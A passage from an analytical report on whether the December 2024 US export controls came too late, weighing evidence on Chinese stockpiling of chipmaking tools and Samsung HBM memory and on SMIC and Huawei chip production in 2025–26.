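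These totals are a poor guide to when the buying happened. Four of the five companies ended their 2024 fiscal years before December, including Lam, whose year ended in June, so the figures leave out much of any final rush in the autumn of 2024.

### Customers that Washington had not yet listed

The committee calls a Chinese company "restricted" if it appears on the Entity List, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that bars US investment. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers cut their sales to companies that were restricted at the time by 56 per cent, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The American listings clearly changed what American companies sold, but did much less to stop the listed companies from buying tools.

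Lam's figures show how quickly sales could move to other customers. Companies already under restriction provided 29 per cent of its Chinese revenue in its 2023 financial year and 7 per cent a year later. Over the same period, the share from companies that Washington restricted later rose from 10 to 52 per cent, and sales to those later-restricted companies rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales from listed factories to substitutes, though it accuses none of the toolmakers of breaking the law.

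Shared ownership made some of the substitutes fairly easy to identify. BIS listed Pengxinwei, a chip factory linked to Huawei, in December 2022. The Shenzhen city government owns Pengxinwei through an investment company that also owns two other chipmakers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. BIS did not list those two until December 2024, when both were already among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

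This is the best evidence in the sales data that the rules came too late. Lam would have needed licences for these sales if BIS had listed the buyers earlier. However, an earlier list could have stopped at most the $3.3 billion, because the committee counts CXMT as restricted and BIS has never put CXMT on the Entity List. Lam's 2024 financial year ended before the press reported a draft rule in July, so publishing the December list that August would have been too late for these machines. BIS would have had to name the companies in its October 2023 round or soon after.

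BIS also approved some of the buying. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and left the rest pending or returned them without a decision. It also approved 39 of a second toolmaker's 66 applications. The committee thinks these licences very likely covered equipment for older chips. The December rules tightened this policy, but officials could have refused the licences at any time without a new rule.

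### ASML's older machines

ASML's most capable deep ultraviolet machines use immersion, a layer of water between lens and wafer that lets them print finer lines. Cheaper "dry" machines do without it. The committee's figures give China's share of the machines ASML sold, by number:

| ASML machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

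Chinese buyers also shifted to an older immersion machine. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion models to China, and Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in 2024. It can make 7 nm chips through multipatterning, but the controls on it covered only certain advanced factories, so other Chinese buyers could still order it freely. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

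Issuing the December rules sooner would have done little about the purchases from ASML, because the rules exempted the Netherlands. Those sales therefore support the claim that the rules were too weak, while Lam's sales to unlisted factories support the claim that they came too late.

### The average price of an imported lithography machine

Higher spending could mean that China was buying more machines of the same kind or moving to better ones. Rhodium Group used Chinese customs data to distinguish between the two. Dividing the value of imports by the number of machines gives an average price, which analysts can compare with prices in the rest of the industry.

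Between the first quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2024, the average price of a lithography system imported into China rose by more than 200 per cent. The worldwide average for ASML's systems, excluding the extreme ultraviolet ones that China cannot buy, rose by roughly 20 per cent, so general inflation in machine prices could explain only a small part of the Chinese increase. Rhodium Group concluded that most of it came from a shift towards more advanced models.

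The average price of imported machines can rise much faster than the price of any one model if buyers shift to more advanced machines. Suppose that in one year China imports eight basic machines at $5 million each and two advanced ones at $50 million each, for an average of $14 million. Two years later, every price has risen by 20 per cent, and China imports three basic machines at $6 million each and seven advanced ones at $60 million each. The average is now $43.8 million, an increase of 213 per cent.

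Rhodium Group argues that if Chinese buyers in a hurry had paid much more for the same machines, the worldwide average price would have risen too, because China took about 90 per cent of ASML's sales of these systems in the first quarter of 2024. If prices had stayed flat everywhere else, a rise of about 22 per cent in China would have been enough to produce the whole worldwide increase.

That is a good answer for ASML but a less secure one for other equipment, since SemiAnalysis reports that Japanese toolmakers earned higher margins on rushed Chinese orders. The comparison is also imprecise, because ASML's 20 per cent is an average over a changing mix of models rather than the price of one machine. But neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a tripling.

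The customs data cannot establish what the better machines are for. A factory that replaces a cheap dry machine with an immersion one raises the average price even if it only wants to make 28 nm chips. The price increases were especially large in Shanghai, where SMIC has its 7 nm lines, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei has been building a network of partner factories. This suggests that some of the machines are for advanced chips, but does not prove it, because both cities also have other chip factories.

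### The peak in late 2023

The shift to costlier machines peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off during 2024. Rhodium Group thinks the American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions of late 2023 may have at least partly cut off China's access to the best equipment. Buyers had expected those restrictions. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributes a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". Each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so a few dozen can move national trade statistics.

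China bought many of its most capable lithography machines before officials drafted the December 2024 rules, so moving faster in the summer of 2024 could not have kept those machines out. This weakens one common version of the argument that the rules came too late. For those machines, the delay that mattered was between the October 2022 US controls and the matching Dutch controls more than a year later.

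The stockpiling was not over by 2024, though. The NXT:1980i orders show that in at least one important category, the number of machines kept growing while the average price leveled off. Chinese buyers had moved on to the best machines they could still get.

### Huawei and CXMT

Huawei publishes no accounts for its chip factories, many of which are nominally independent companies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27 per cent from 2023 and from practically nothing in 2022. On these figures, Huawei became the world's fourth-largest buyer of such equipment within two years.

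The estimate dates from autumn 2024, so it was partly a forecast. It implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023, which means most of the growth since 2022 came before 2024, the year in which critics say Washington delayed. The figures are also rough. They total about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024, but SemiAnalysis later wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools for its own factories and for reverse engineering. The later figure may use a narrower definition.

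SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, but gives no dollar total. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, CXMT was a customer of four of the five toolmakers, and its unrestricted affiliate, Changxin Jidian, of all five.

CXMT's purchases are good evidence that leaked drafts encourage hoarding. They support the charge that BIS acted too late less well, because BIS never imposed the listing CXMT feared. CXMT's factories were also growing fast enough to use a good deal of the equipment. The stockpile becomes valuable only if the United States or its allies later cut CXMT off. The administration threatened a listing and then dropped it, which gave CXMT a reason to prepare and left it free to keep buying.

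### From machines to chips

None of these purchases is direct evidence of advanced chip production, because factories for older chips use many of the same machines. Rhodium Group expected China to add more capacity for older chips over the following few years than the rest of the world combined, and toolmakers have generally attributed their Chinese sales to this expansion. The committee acknowledges that the NXT:1980i suits 28 nm factories and says only that China "could be diverting" the machines to advanced production.

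Some diversion or hoarding certainly took place. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that chipmakers bought some of their ASML machines second-hand from other countries. Toolmakers' sales of new equipment would not include these purchases, so company accounts may understate how much equipment China has.

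The American Enterprise Institute estimates that 90 immersion lithography machines could produce "several million" wafers a year. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, one machine can make 2.4 million passes a year, and 90 can make about 216 million. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, a dozen or so of which take two to four passes each on older machines. Each wafer therefore needs roughly 100 passes, so the 90 machines could produce about two million wafers a year if they did every step. The institute's higher estimate is plausible if cheaper machines handle the coarser layers.

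SemiAnalysis put SMIC's entire advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. Running nonstop at top speed, a single year's purchases of one type of machine could support nearly four times that. Repairs and slower running speeds are not enough to explain such a large gap. Most of the machines must therefore have been making older chips, waiting for other equipment or sitting partly idle. The committee similarly found that China's capacity for advanced processors had expanded only to a limited extent since 2020, despite the money spent.

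*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that China has a stock of 343 immersion machines and 270 ASML scanners able to make 7 nm chips. These numbers probably cover the whole fleet, including machines that have been running in factories for years, so they measure what China could use if it gave up other production. That is considerably more than it has in reserve.

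### Spare parts and servicing

Defenders of the controls reply that chipmaking machines drift out of adjustment and wear out, so a stockpile loses value if nobody can maintain it. The US government was counting on this kind of decline. The American Enterprise Institute says that China's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

The October 2022 servicing ban was a partial test of this idea for American equipment. American suppliers began withdrawing their staff after the ban, Fortune (2024) reported. But SMIC used American machines bought before the ban to help make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale in 2023. The loss of American engineers evidently did not stop production within a year. It may still have lowered yields, and SMIC could have been using up spare parts that it cannot replace.

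The US restrictions have hardly been tested on lithography so far. ASML responded to them by telling its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines. One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China, and the committee cites news reports that the company was upgrading it. ASML had also applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure and Si'En. BIS had approved none of those applications when the committee saw them, but ASML can send most goods from the Netherlands without BIS approval.

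Later restrictions have narrowed what ASML may service or upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. Chinese companies have responded by reverse-engineering some components and buying others on the grey market to improve the machines' alignment, stability and speed. This suggests that the limits cause inconvenience and expense, but that Chinese engineers can do part of the work themselves, which makes a sudden collapse unlikely.

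There is little public evidence of machines standing idle for lack of parts. In September 2026 SMIC and other leading Chinese chipmakers still relied on ASML's machines for production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). This does not refute the argument about decay, which depends on a full servicing ban that the allies never imposed. But it does mean that defenders of the December 2024 rules cannot count decay as something the rules achieved. At best, the Netherlands and Japan could still deliver that benefit by imposing such a ban.

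### Sales since the rules

Sales to China did not collapse after December 2024. According to the committee's figures, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell slightly in the first months of 2025 from the 2024 level but stayed above the 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the companies had changed course or only postponed some deliveries.

HardverFokusz's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) puts China at 41 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. The committee's lower figure of 36 per cent for 2024 covers all revenue, while the Hungarian site's figures probably leave out servicing. ASML's chief executive had expected China to provide only "a bit over 25%" of system sales in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that China's share was 42 per cent in the third quarter of that year, and more than nine-tenths of the Chinese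 orders were for deep ultraviolet machines.

China's share of ASML's system sales fell in 2026, to 19 per cent in the first quarter and 14 per cent in the second, according to TrendForce. The December 2024 rules are unlikely to explain the decline, because they largely exempted ASML and had been in force for more than a year. Chinese factories may have been putting machines they had already bought into use. China's share could also have fallen because other customers bought more, even if sales to China held steady.

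Falling imports of other tools would be even harder to interpret. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports, based on interviews, that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC have replaced foreign machines for etching, deposition, measurement and polishing with Chinese ones. The committee reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market had already risen from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023. If a Chinese factory stops importing etching machines because it has found a good domestic supplier, the drop in imports will look like a success for the controls even though they may be failing.

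### The three-year buffer

TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, an account of a Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, says that CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines to cover three years of expansion. In September 2026 this circulated as a much broader claim, that China had stockpiled enough chipmaking machines to last three years.

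The buffer belongs to two memory makers and does not cover SMIC or Huawei's own factories. It consists of lithography machines, which cannot make a chip without etching, deposition and measuring equipment. The three-year figure also depends on how fast the companies grow. If they grew twice as fast, the same machines would last eighteen months. It is also unclear how much of the buffer dates from before December 2024. ASML could still lawfully sell to CXMT after that, so issuing the same rules earlier would not necessarily have made the buffer smaller.

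The stockpile mainly affects future controls. If the Netherlands banned all exports of immersion machines to China tomorrow, CXMT and YMTC could apparently keep expanding until about 2029 before lithography held them back. China would use that time to develop its own machines. The Shanghai company Yuliangsheng plans to build 12 deep ultraviolet machines by the end of 2026, but chipmakers are still testing its machines on simpler chips. The lenses reportedly come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells such optics only to ASML. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expects the Chinese machines to need several years to approach ASML's productivity.

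## Estimates of the high-bandwidth memory stockpile

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as chipmaking machines. Journalists reported on the buying as it happened, so the dates are fairly certain, but the quantities are much less so because nearly all of them come from one research firm. The hardest figure to check is the number of stacks Samsung shipped to China in the last month before the ban, which is also the most important one for judging whether the rules came too late.

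### From early 2024 to the deadline

The fullest early account is Reuters' *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024), published on 6 August. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and some startups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected American restrictions. The buying had picked up early in the year. One of them said China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

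Most of this demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the best memory then available. Samsung was almost the only maker with any to spare. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK Hynix, which concentrated on newer grades, had sold out for the year.

Some of these purchases were for ordinary production. Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips, and a company planning to make more chips would have bought more memory even without a ban. Reuters said the size of the stockpile was hard to estimate and gave no figure.

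On 31 July, Freifeld described the planned rule on chipmaking tools, and a Bloomberg report, *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024), covered memory. Bloomberg's sources said the administration was considering a ban on HBM2 and everything newer, and might publish the rule in late August. Reuters' *US mulls new curbs on China's access to AI memory chips* relayed the story the same day. Chinese buyers therefore had a good description of the memory ban 153 days before anyone had to comply with it.

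No rule came in August, so buyers had three more months to stockpile. On 27 November, Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) repeated a forecast by Wired that the rules could come the following Monday. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced them that day, 2 December, but did not require compliance with the HBM controls until 31 December.

### One estimate, repeated

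In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, including 7 million between the ban's announcement and the deadline. It put the total, including other suppliers and routes, at 13 million. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei. The article wrongly describes the ban as covering only memory "more advanced than HBM2E". BIS wrote that its threshold covered every HBM stack then in production, and the rush for HBM2E would make little sense if the ban had exempted it.

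SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* had already given the total of 13 million stacks in the spring of 2025, but as the amount that Huawei alone had stockpiled. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) repeated that claim in April. By September, SemiAnalysis was attributing the same 13 million stacks to China as a whole, and it does not explain the change. If a fifth of the memory went to other companies, Huawei had 2.6 million fewer stacks than the earlier version implies, and those 2.6 million would be enough for 325,000 of its 910C chips.

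Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also uses the figure of 13 million stacks. It adds assumptions about how much memory reached Huawei and how much Huawei has used, but it gives no count of its own, so it does not independently confirm the figure. The 13 million stacks reported by SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and the Korean press therefore count as a single estimate.

SemiAnalysis has not published its method, and its charts list only its own data and company reports as sources. An analyst without access to Samsung's order books would usually estimate the company's HBM revenue from China and divide by the price of a stack. Samsung publishes neither number, so both are uncertain. If the revenue were $2 billion, for example, Samsung would have sold 10 million stacks at $200 each, or 6.7 million at $300 each.

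DIGITIMES, a technology publication, uses trade statistics, taking South Korea's exports of multi-chip packages as a stand-in for HBM shipments. But that category also includes other kinds of memory, and a shipment that passes through a distributor in a third country will appear under the wrong destination.

It is also unclear whether all 13 million stacks were in storage when the ban began. SemiAnalysis writes that China had "procured" them, which could include memory that Huawei had already used. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs. A 910B carries 64 gigabytes of memory, or four of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Epoch AI assumes, so those chips needed at least 2 million stacks. If the 13 million includes those stacks, China entered 2025 with about 11 million.

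### Testing the estimate against Samsung's results

Samsung's results for the last quarter of 2024 provide a partial check from a source other than SemiAnalysis. The company said its HBM sales were 1.9 times those of the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Supply Enhanced HBM3E by Q1 End* (2025). This increase is consistent with a rush before the deadline, but it also roughly limits how large the rush could have been.

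Samsung's HBM revenue rose 90 per cent from the third quarter to the fourth. If China's share in the third quarter was still 30 per cent, as in the first half of the year, and sales to everyone else then stayed flat, sales to Chinese customers would have quadrupled. With total third-quarter revenue indexed to 100, they would have risen from 30 to 120, while sales to everyone else stayed at 70.

SemiAnalysis' figures imply a steeper jump. Subtracting December's 7 million stacks from the total of 11.4 million leaves 4.4 million for the whole period before December. If those were spread evenly over the first eleven months of 2024, at 400,000 a month, the third quarter would come to 1.2 million and the fourth to 7.8 million, six and a half times as much.

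The two sets of figures may be partly reconcilable. Chinese buying may have sped up in the summer, which would make the jump in the autumn smaller. Samsung may have cut its prices to clear old stock, or sold less to other customers. SemiAnalysis gives 7 million for a single month but may have meant the whole quarter, because it goes on to say that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". With 7 million for the quarter and 4.4 million spread over the previous nine months, the monthly rate rises a little less than fivefold. Even so, the check makes 7 million stacks in 29 days look high, and the number is better treated as a ceiling.

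Selling 7 million stacks in a December rush would have brought Samsung a large but believable amount of revenue. Epoch AI values smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. At that price, a 16-gigabyte stack costs $240, and 7 million cost about $1.7 billion. The Korea Times puts Samsung's 2024 memory revenue at 84.46 trillion won, or roughly $5 billion a month, so the rush would have equalled about a third of an average month's memory sales.

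Broader export figures are of little use for estimating the stockpile. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) reports that Samsung's exports to China rose by 53.9 per cent in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won. But that total includes phones, televisions and every kind of chip, and Samsung's worldwide memory revenue grew faster, by 91 per cent. All 11.4 million stacks, at $240 each, would account for about a sixth of the increase in exports to China.

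A slump after the deadline would support the idea of a rush before it. In *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E*, Samsung executive Kim Jae-june predicted a temporary gap in demand, but he attributed it both to the export controls and to customers waiting for an improved version of Samsung's newest memory. DIGITIMES reports that South Korea's exports of multi-chip packages to Taiwan halved in January 2025, to $994 million. The ban did not apply to Taiwan, where TSMC packages AI chips for American designers, so HBM sales could evidently fall sharply that winter for other reasons.

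There is good evidence of a large rush to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, but the figure of 7 million stacks comes from a single firm that did not explain its estimate. Samsung's results are consistent with that figure only under additional assumptions.

### From stacks to chips

Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1,625,000 chips, given as "1.6 million" in SemiAnalysis' articles. The 7 million from the last month are enough for 875,000. Both results assume that every stack reached Huawei and every finished package worked.

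Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80 per cent of packages worked. A package that fails usually takes its memory with it, because the stacks are bonded in place. The calculation for the last month then runs as follows:

7,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 560,000 chips

The same method gives 1.04 million chips for all 13 million stacks. Epoch AI's estimate is less precise: "more than 10 million" stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. To reach the upper end of that range, Huawei would have to put part of the memory into 910Bs, which use half as much.

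The upper estimate is that the delay between announcement and compliance enabled Huawei to make 560,000 additional chips. This estimate depends on the doubtful figure of 7 million. It assumes that an immediate ban would have stopped all of those stacks, although some would already have been on their way and others might have reached China illegally. It also assumes that Huawei had enough processor dies and packaging capacity to use them all.

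Chinese companies would also have ordered more in October and November if they had expected BIS to enforce the ban at once. The press had been predicting the ban since July, but buyers could leave some orders until December because they could reasonably hope for a grace period. An immediate ban would therefore have worked better if it had taken them by surprise.

Huawei probably needed the memory from that month by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei put stockpiled memory into about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs over late 2024 and 2025. Each 910B uses four stacks and each 910C uses eight, so if a fifth of packages failed, these chips took about 7.6 million stacks. Without the last month's 7 million stacks, China would have had 6 million, and Huawei's 80 per cent share would have been 4.8 million. On these assumptions, Huawei would have run out in 2025 unless it had found other memory or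 made fewer chips.

With the 7 million included, Huawei's share was 10.4 million, of which 2.8 million stacks remained at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder is much less certain than the total, because even small errors in the total carry over in full to the remainder. If China had collected 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, Huawei's share would have been 8 million, leaving enough for only 40,000 chips. If Huawei had received 90 per cent of the 13 million, the remainder would have been enough for 410,000.

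SemiAnalysis' numbers can also be used to compare the delay in issuing the rule with the delay in enforcing it. If Samsung shipped about 400,000 stacks a month before December, it shipped 1.2 million during the three months of further bargaining from September to November, compared with 7 million in the 29-day grace period. An August rule with the same grace period would probably have set off the same kind of rush in September, so issuing the rule earlier would have blocked far fewer stacks than enforcing it on the day it came out.

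### The case for the grace period

When BIS explained the Footnote 5 rule on tools, it said it had staggered the dates because companies needed time to prepare. It added that it would allow such time only "where possible consistent with U.S. national security". The need for preparation is a good reason to stagger the dates for tools, because the entries run to many pages and a supplier may have to check hundreds of parts against them.

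The argument that companies needed a month to work out what the rule covered is weak for HBM, because three companies made the product and BIS had already told them that all of it was covered.

An overnight ban could have stranded the goods of foreign companies that sent HBM to China for packaging. BIS addressed this separately by adding HBM to an existing temporary general licence, which companies can use without applying. It made the licence valid for HBM until the end of 2026 "to allow for adjustment to the new controls". The licence covers memory for ordinary electronics and for AI chips whose final users are neither in China nor Chinese-owned. BIS also presumed approval for other sales to foreign-owned firms in China. The extra month therefore mattered most for sales that these measures did not protect, above all those to Chinese designers of AI chips.

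Patel's defence of the delay is a better argument. He told ChinaTalk that Samsung had few other buyers for HBM2E, whereas Nvidia could sell its AI chips to other customers when Washington restricted their sale to China, because the chips were scarce worldwide.

The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* took the opposite view, that memory barred from China would become available to Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers. This is plausible for factory capacity, since Samsung could switch production lines from HBM2E to newer memory over several months. But it doesn't apply to stacks that were already finished, so Patel was probably right about existing stock.

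Samsung may bear more responsibility for the stock than his argument suggests. Epoch AI's model of Chinese production allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip. If Samsung's timing was similar, much of what it shipped in December began as wafers in the summer, around the time Bloomberg reported a ban on HBM2 and above on 31 July. Samsung could not have made 7 million stacks in response to the December announcement, so it must already have had them in storage or in production. It could have started fewer after the July report.

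But the main difficulty with Patel's argument is that it also counts against the grace period. If nobody outside China wanted HBM2E, the grace period let nearly all of Samsung's remaining stacks go there, not just the portion that China would have bought alongside many other buyers.

Officials could also have estimated what the concession was worth to Samsung. At $240 a stack, the company stood to lose at most about $1.7 billion in sales without it, compared with profits of 15.1 trillion won ($10.4 billion) from its chip business in 2024. That loss would have hurt a company already struggling to qualify its newest memory with Nvidia, and it would have annoyed South Korea, whose help Washington needed to stop smuggling. A cap would have been a reasonable compromise. If BIS had capped Samsung's shipments at their earlier monthly average of 400,000 stacks, the grace period would have given Huawei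 enough memory for about 32,000 chips under Epoch AI's assumptions, against 560,000 without a cap. BIS set no limit. Allowing a month of unlimited memory shipments was a mistake, even if the true figure is only half of what SemiAnalysis estimates.

### What Huawei can do with HBM2E

Huawei can get more chips from its supply of old memory only by using less memory in each chip or by losing fewer chips during packaging. If its packaging yield rose from 80 to 90 per cent, the 2.8 million stacks that Epoch AI estimates remained at the start of 2026 would make 315,000 chips instead of 280,000.

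Huawei also cannot use the Samsung stacks in every chip. Its newer Ascend 950DT holds four stacks, and the smaller version of the chip needs 96 gigabytes of memory with a combined speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second. Each stack must therefore hold 24 gigabytes and deliver 1,000 gigabytes per second. A Samsung stack holds 16 gigabytes and delivers about 400 gigabytes per second in the 910C, which uses eight of them to reach about 3,200. Four Samsung stacks in a 950DT would provide two-thirds of the required capacity and about two-fifths of the required speed.

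Huawei could perhaps design another package that holds more of the old stacks, but it cannot renew its supply of them. The other new model, the 950PR, appears to avoid the problem by using a slower kind of memory that is easier to get in China. Epoch AI therefore expects the leftover HBM2E to go into more 910Cs. Some foreign memory has also reached China illegally since the ban, which would let the old stock last longer, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of the amount "highly uncertain and speculative".

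Using up the old memory this way takes a lot of silicon. A 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while a 950 has two of about 400. Huawei got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC. Once those are gone, SMIC must supply about two-thirds more silicon for each 910C than for a 950, and the larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

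## Production estimates and teardowns of SMIC and Huawei chips in 2025

Before the December 2024 rules, SMIC was already struggling to make the processor dies that Huawei would need to pair with its hoarded memory. *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) reported two weeks before the rules that SMIC's 7 nm lines had poor yields and reliability problems. Huawei was designing its next two Ascend processors around 7 nm and expected to stay there until at least 2026. On at least one trial line, engineers had replaced Chinese machines with foreign ones to keep output reasonable. Defenders of the rules therefore cannot credit them with the poor yields of early 2025.

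According to TechPowerUp, the Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield on Huawei's Ascend chips had risen from 20 to 40 per cent within a year, and that the line was making a profit for the first time. Huawei and SMIC were aiming for 60 per cent.

The size of the die explains much of the difficulty. If defects fall evenly across a wafer and a fraction Y of dies with area A have none, then a fraction Y^(B/A) of dies with area B will have none. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. For a 910C die, at about 665 square millimetres, the formula gives 18 per cent, close to the yield that the Financial Times reported before the improvement. SMIC could therefore get a tolerable yield on phone chips but a very low one on AI chips from the same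 machines.

A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies. At a 40 per cent yield, 32 work, enough for 16 chips. At the same defect density, the wafer would yield roughly 370 working phone processors. Gao and Wu report that Huawei needs tens of millions of those a year. SemiAnalysis writes that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

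Packaging causes further losses. According to TrendForce's summary of a CSIS report, about 75 per cent of 910Cs survive packaging, slightly fewer than the 80 per cent Epoch AI assumes.

### SMIC's advanced capacity

SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make a total of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. It calls the figure conservative and forecast 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives a much lower figure from Nikkei's sources, who put China's entire output of such wafers at fewer than 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

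Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, since a factory that is still installing machines and correcting its process produces less than its nominal capacity. But both figures can be right only if SMIC was using less than half of its advanced capacity. It reported using 95.8 per cent of its capacity across all its factories in the third quarter of 2025.

The bank UBS provides a third estimate, which Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets as 30,000 to 50,000 wafer starts a month in China in 2025 at 22/28 nm and below. On that reading, 7 nm capacity would be considerably lower. However, the UBS note it quotes refers to the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced factories, which could mean the capacity they added during the year. In that case, UBS does not contradict SemiAnalysis.

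Public evidence does not settle whether the true figure is nearer 20,000 or 45,000 wafers a month, but either would have been enough for a large number of Ascend chips. At a 40 per cent yield, a million working dies a year take about 2,600 wafers a month, which is 6 per cent of the higher figure and 13 per cent of the lower. SemiAnalysis, however, overstates the output when it writes that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies before any losses, so it presumably meant millions a year.

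Advanced production has also spread beyond SMIC. The heise article *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now make 7 nm-class chips and expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

### The Kirin 9030 and the N+3 process

In late 2025 Huawei put a new processor, the Kirin 9030, in its Mate 80 phones. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that SMIC made the processor with N+3, a denser version of its 7 nm technology. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025) places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

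In June 2026, SemiAnalysis' teardown laboratory published measurements of N+3, SMIC's best process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) puts its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, calculated from the area of two standard circuits. This figure measures how tightly the process can pack transistors, not how many are on the chip. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, reaches 107.7 on the same measure. Epoch AI gives about 224 for TSMC's N3P, which will make Nvidia's Rubin processors, so N+3 is about half as dense as the process Nvidia is moving to.

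SMIC reached this density without extreme ultraviolet machines by using a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning. To make the transistors' fins, a lithography machine probably first prints lines 128 nm apart, which older equipment can do easily. Another machine coats the sides of each line with a thin film. Etching then removes the original lines and leaves the coatings standing, which doubles the number of lines. Repeating these steps doubles the number again and leaves lines 32 nm apart. SMIC appears to use the same method for the chip's finest wires, whereas TSMC's N6 needs only one doubling.

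The December rules added controls on equipment for this kind of work, yet SMIC was shipping N+3 chips within a year. That is some evidence against the claim that the rules would stop its progress, but SMIC may have developed the process on machines it bought before December 2024, and the teardown does not show when it bought them.

The earlier ban on extreme ultraviolet machines still has visible effects. STEEL Team and colleagues found that one of Apple's low-power processor cores did 20 per cent more work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

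Some of the phones also contained memory from CXMT, in a package dated November 2025. This was ordinary phone memory, not HBM. STEEL Team and colleagues put its density at about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, and the December rules class DRAM as advanced above 0.288. On that rough measurement, CXMT was mass-producing memory just over BIS's threshold, at a factory whose owner BIS had chosen not to blacklist. A supplier that knew which factory made the memory would need a licence to equip that factory.

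TechInsights argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that yields on dies as large as those in AI chips would be too low for N+3 to be viable. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has since used N+3 for the Ascend 950, one version of which was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The 950's dies are smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each. By the formula above, this would raise a 40 per cent yield to 58 per cent if defect density stayed the same, but defect density may be higher because N+3 is newer and more complicated than the process it replaces.

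STEEL Team and colleagues also report that SMIC is licensing N+3 and its predecessor, N+2, to Hua Hong at the government's direction. They point out that this makes sanctions aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

### SMIC's results in 2026

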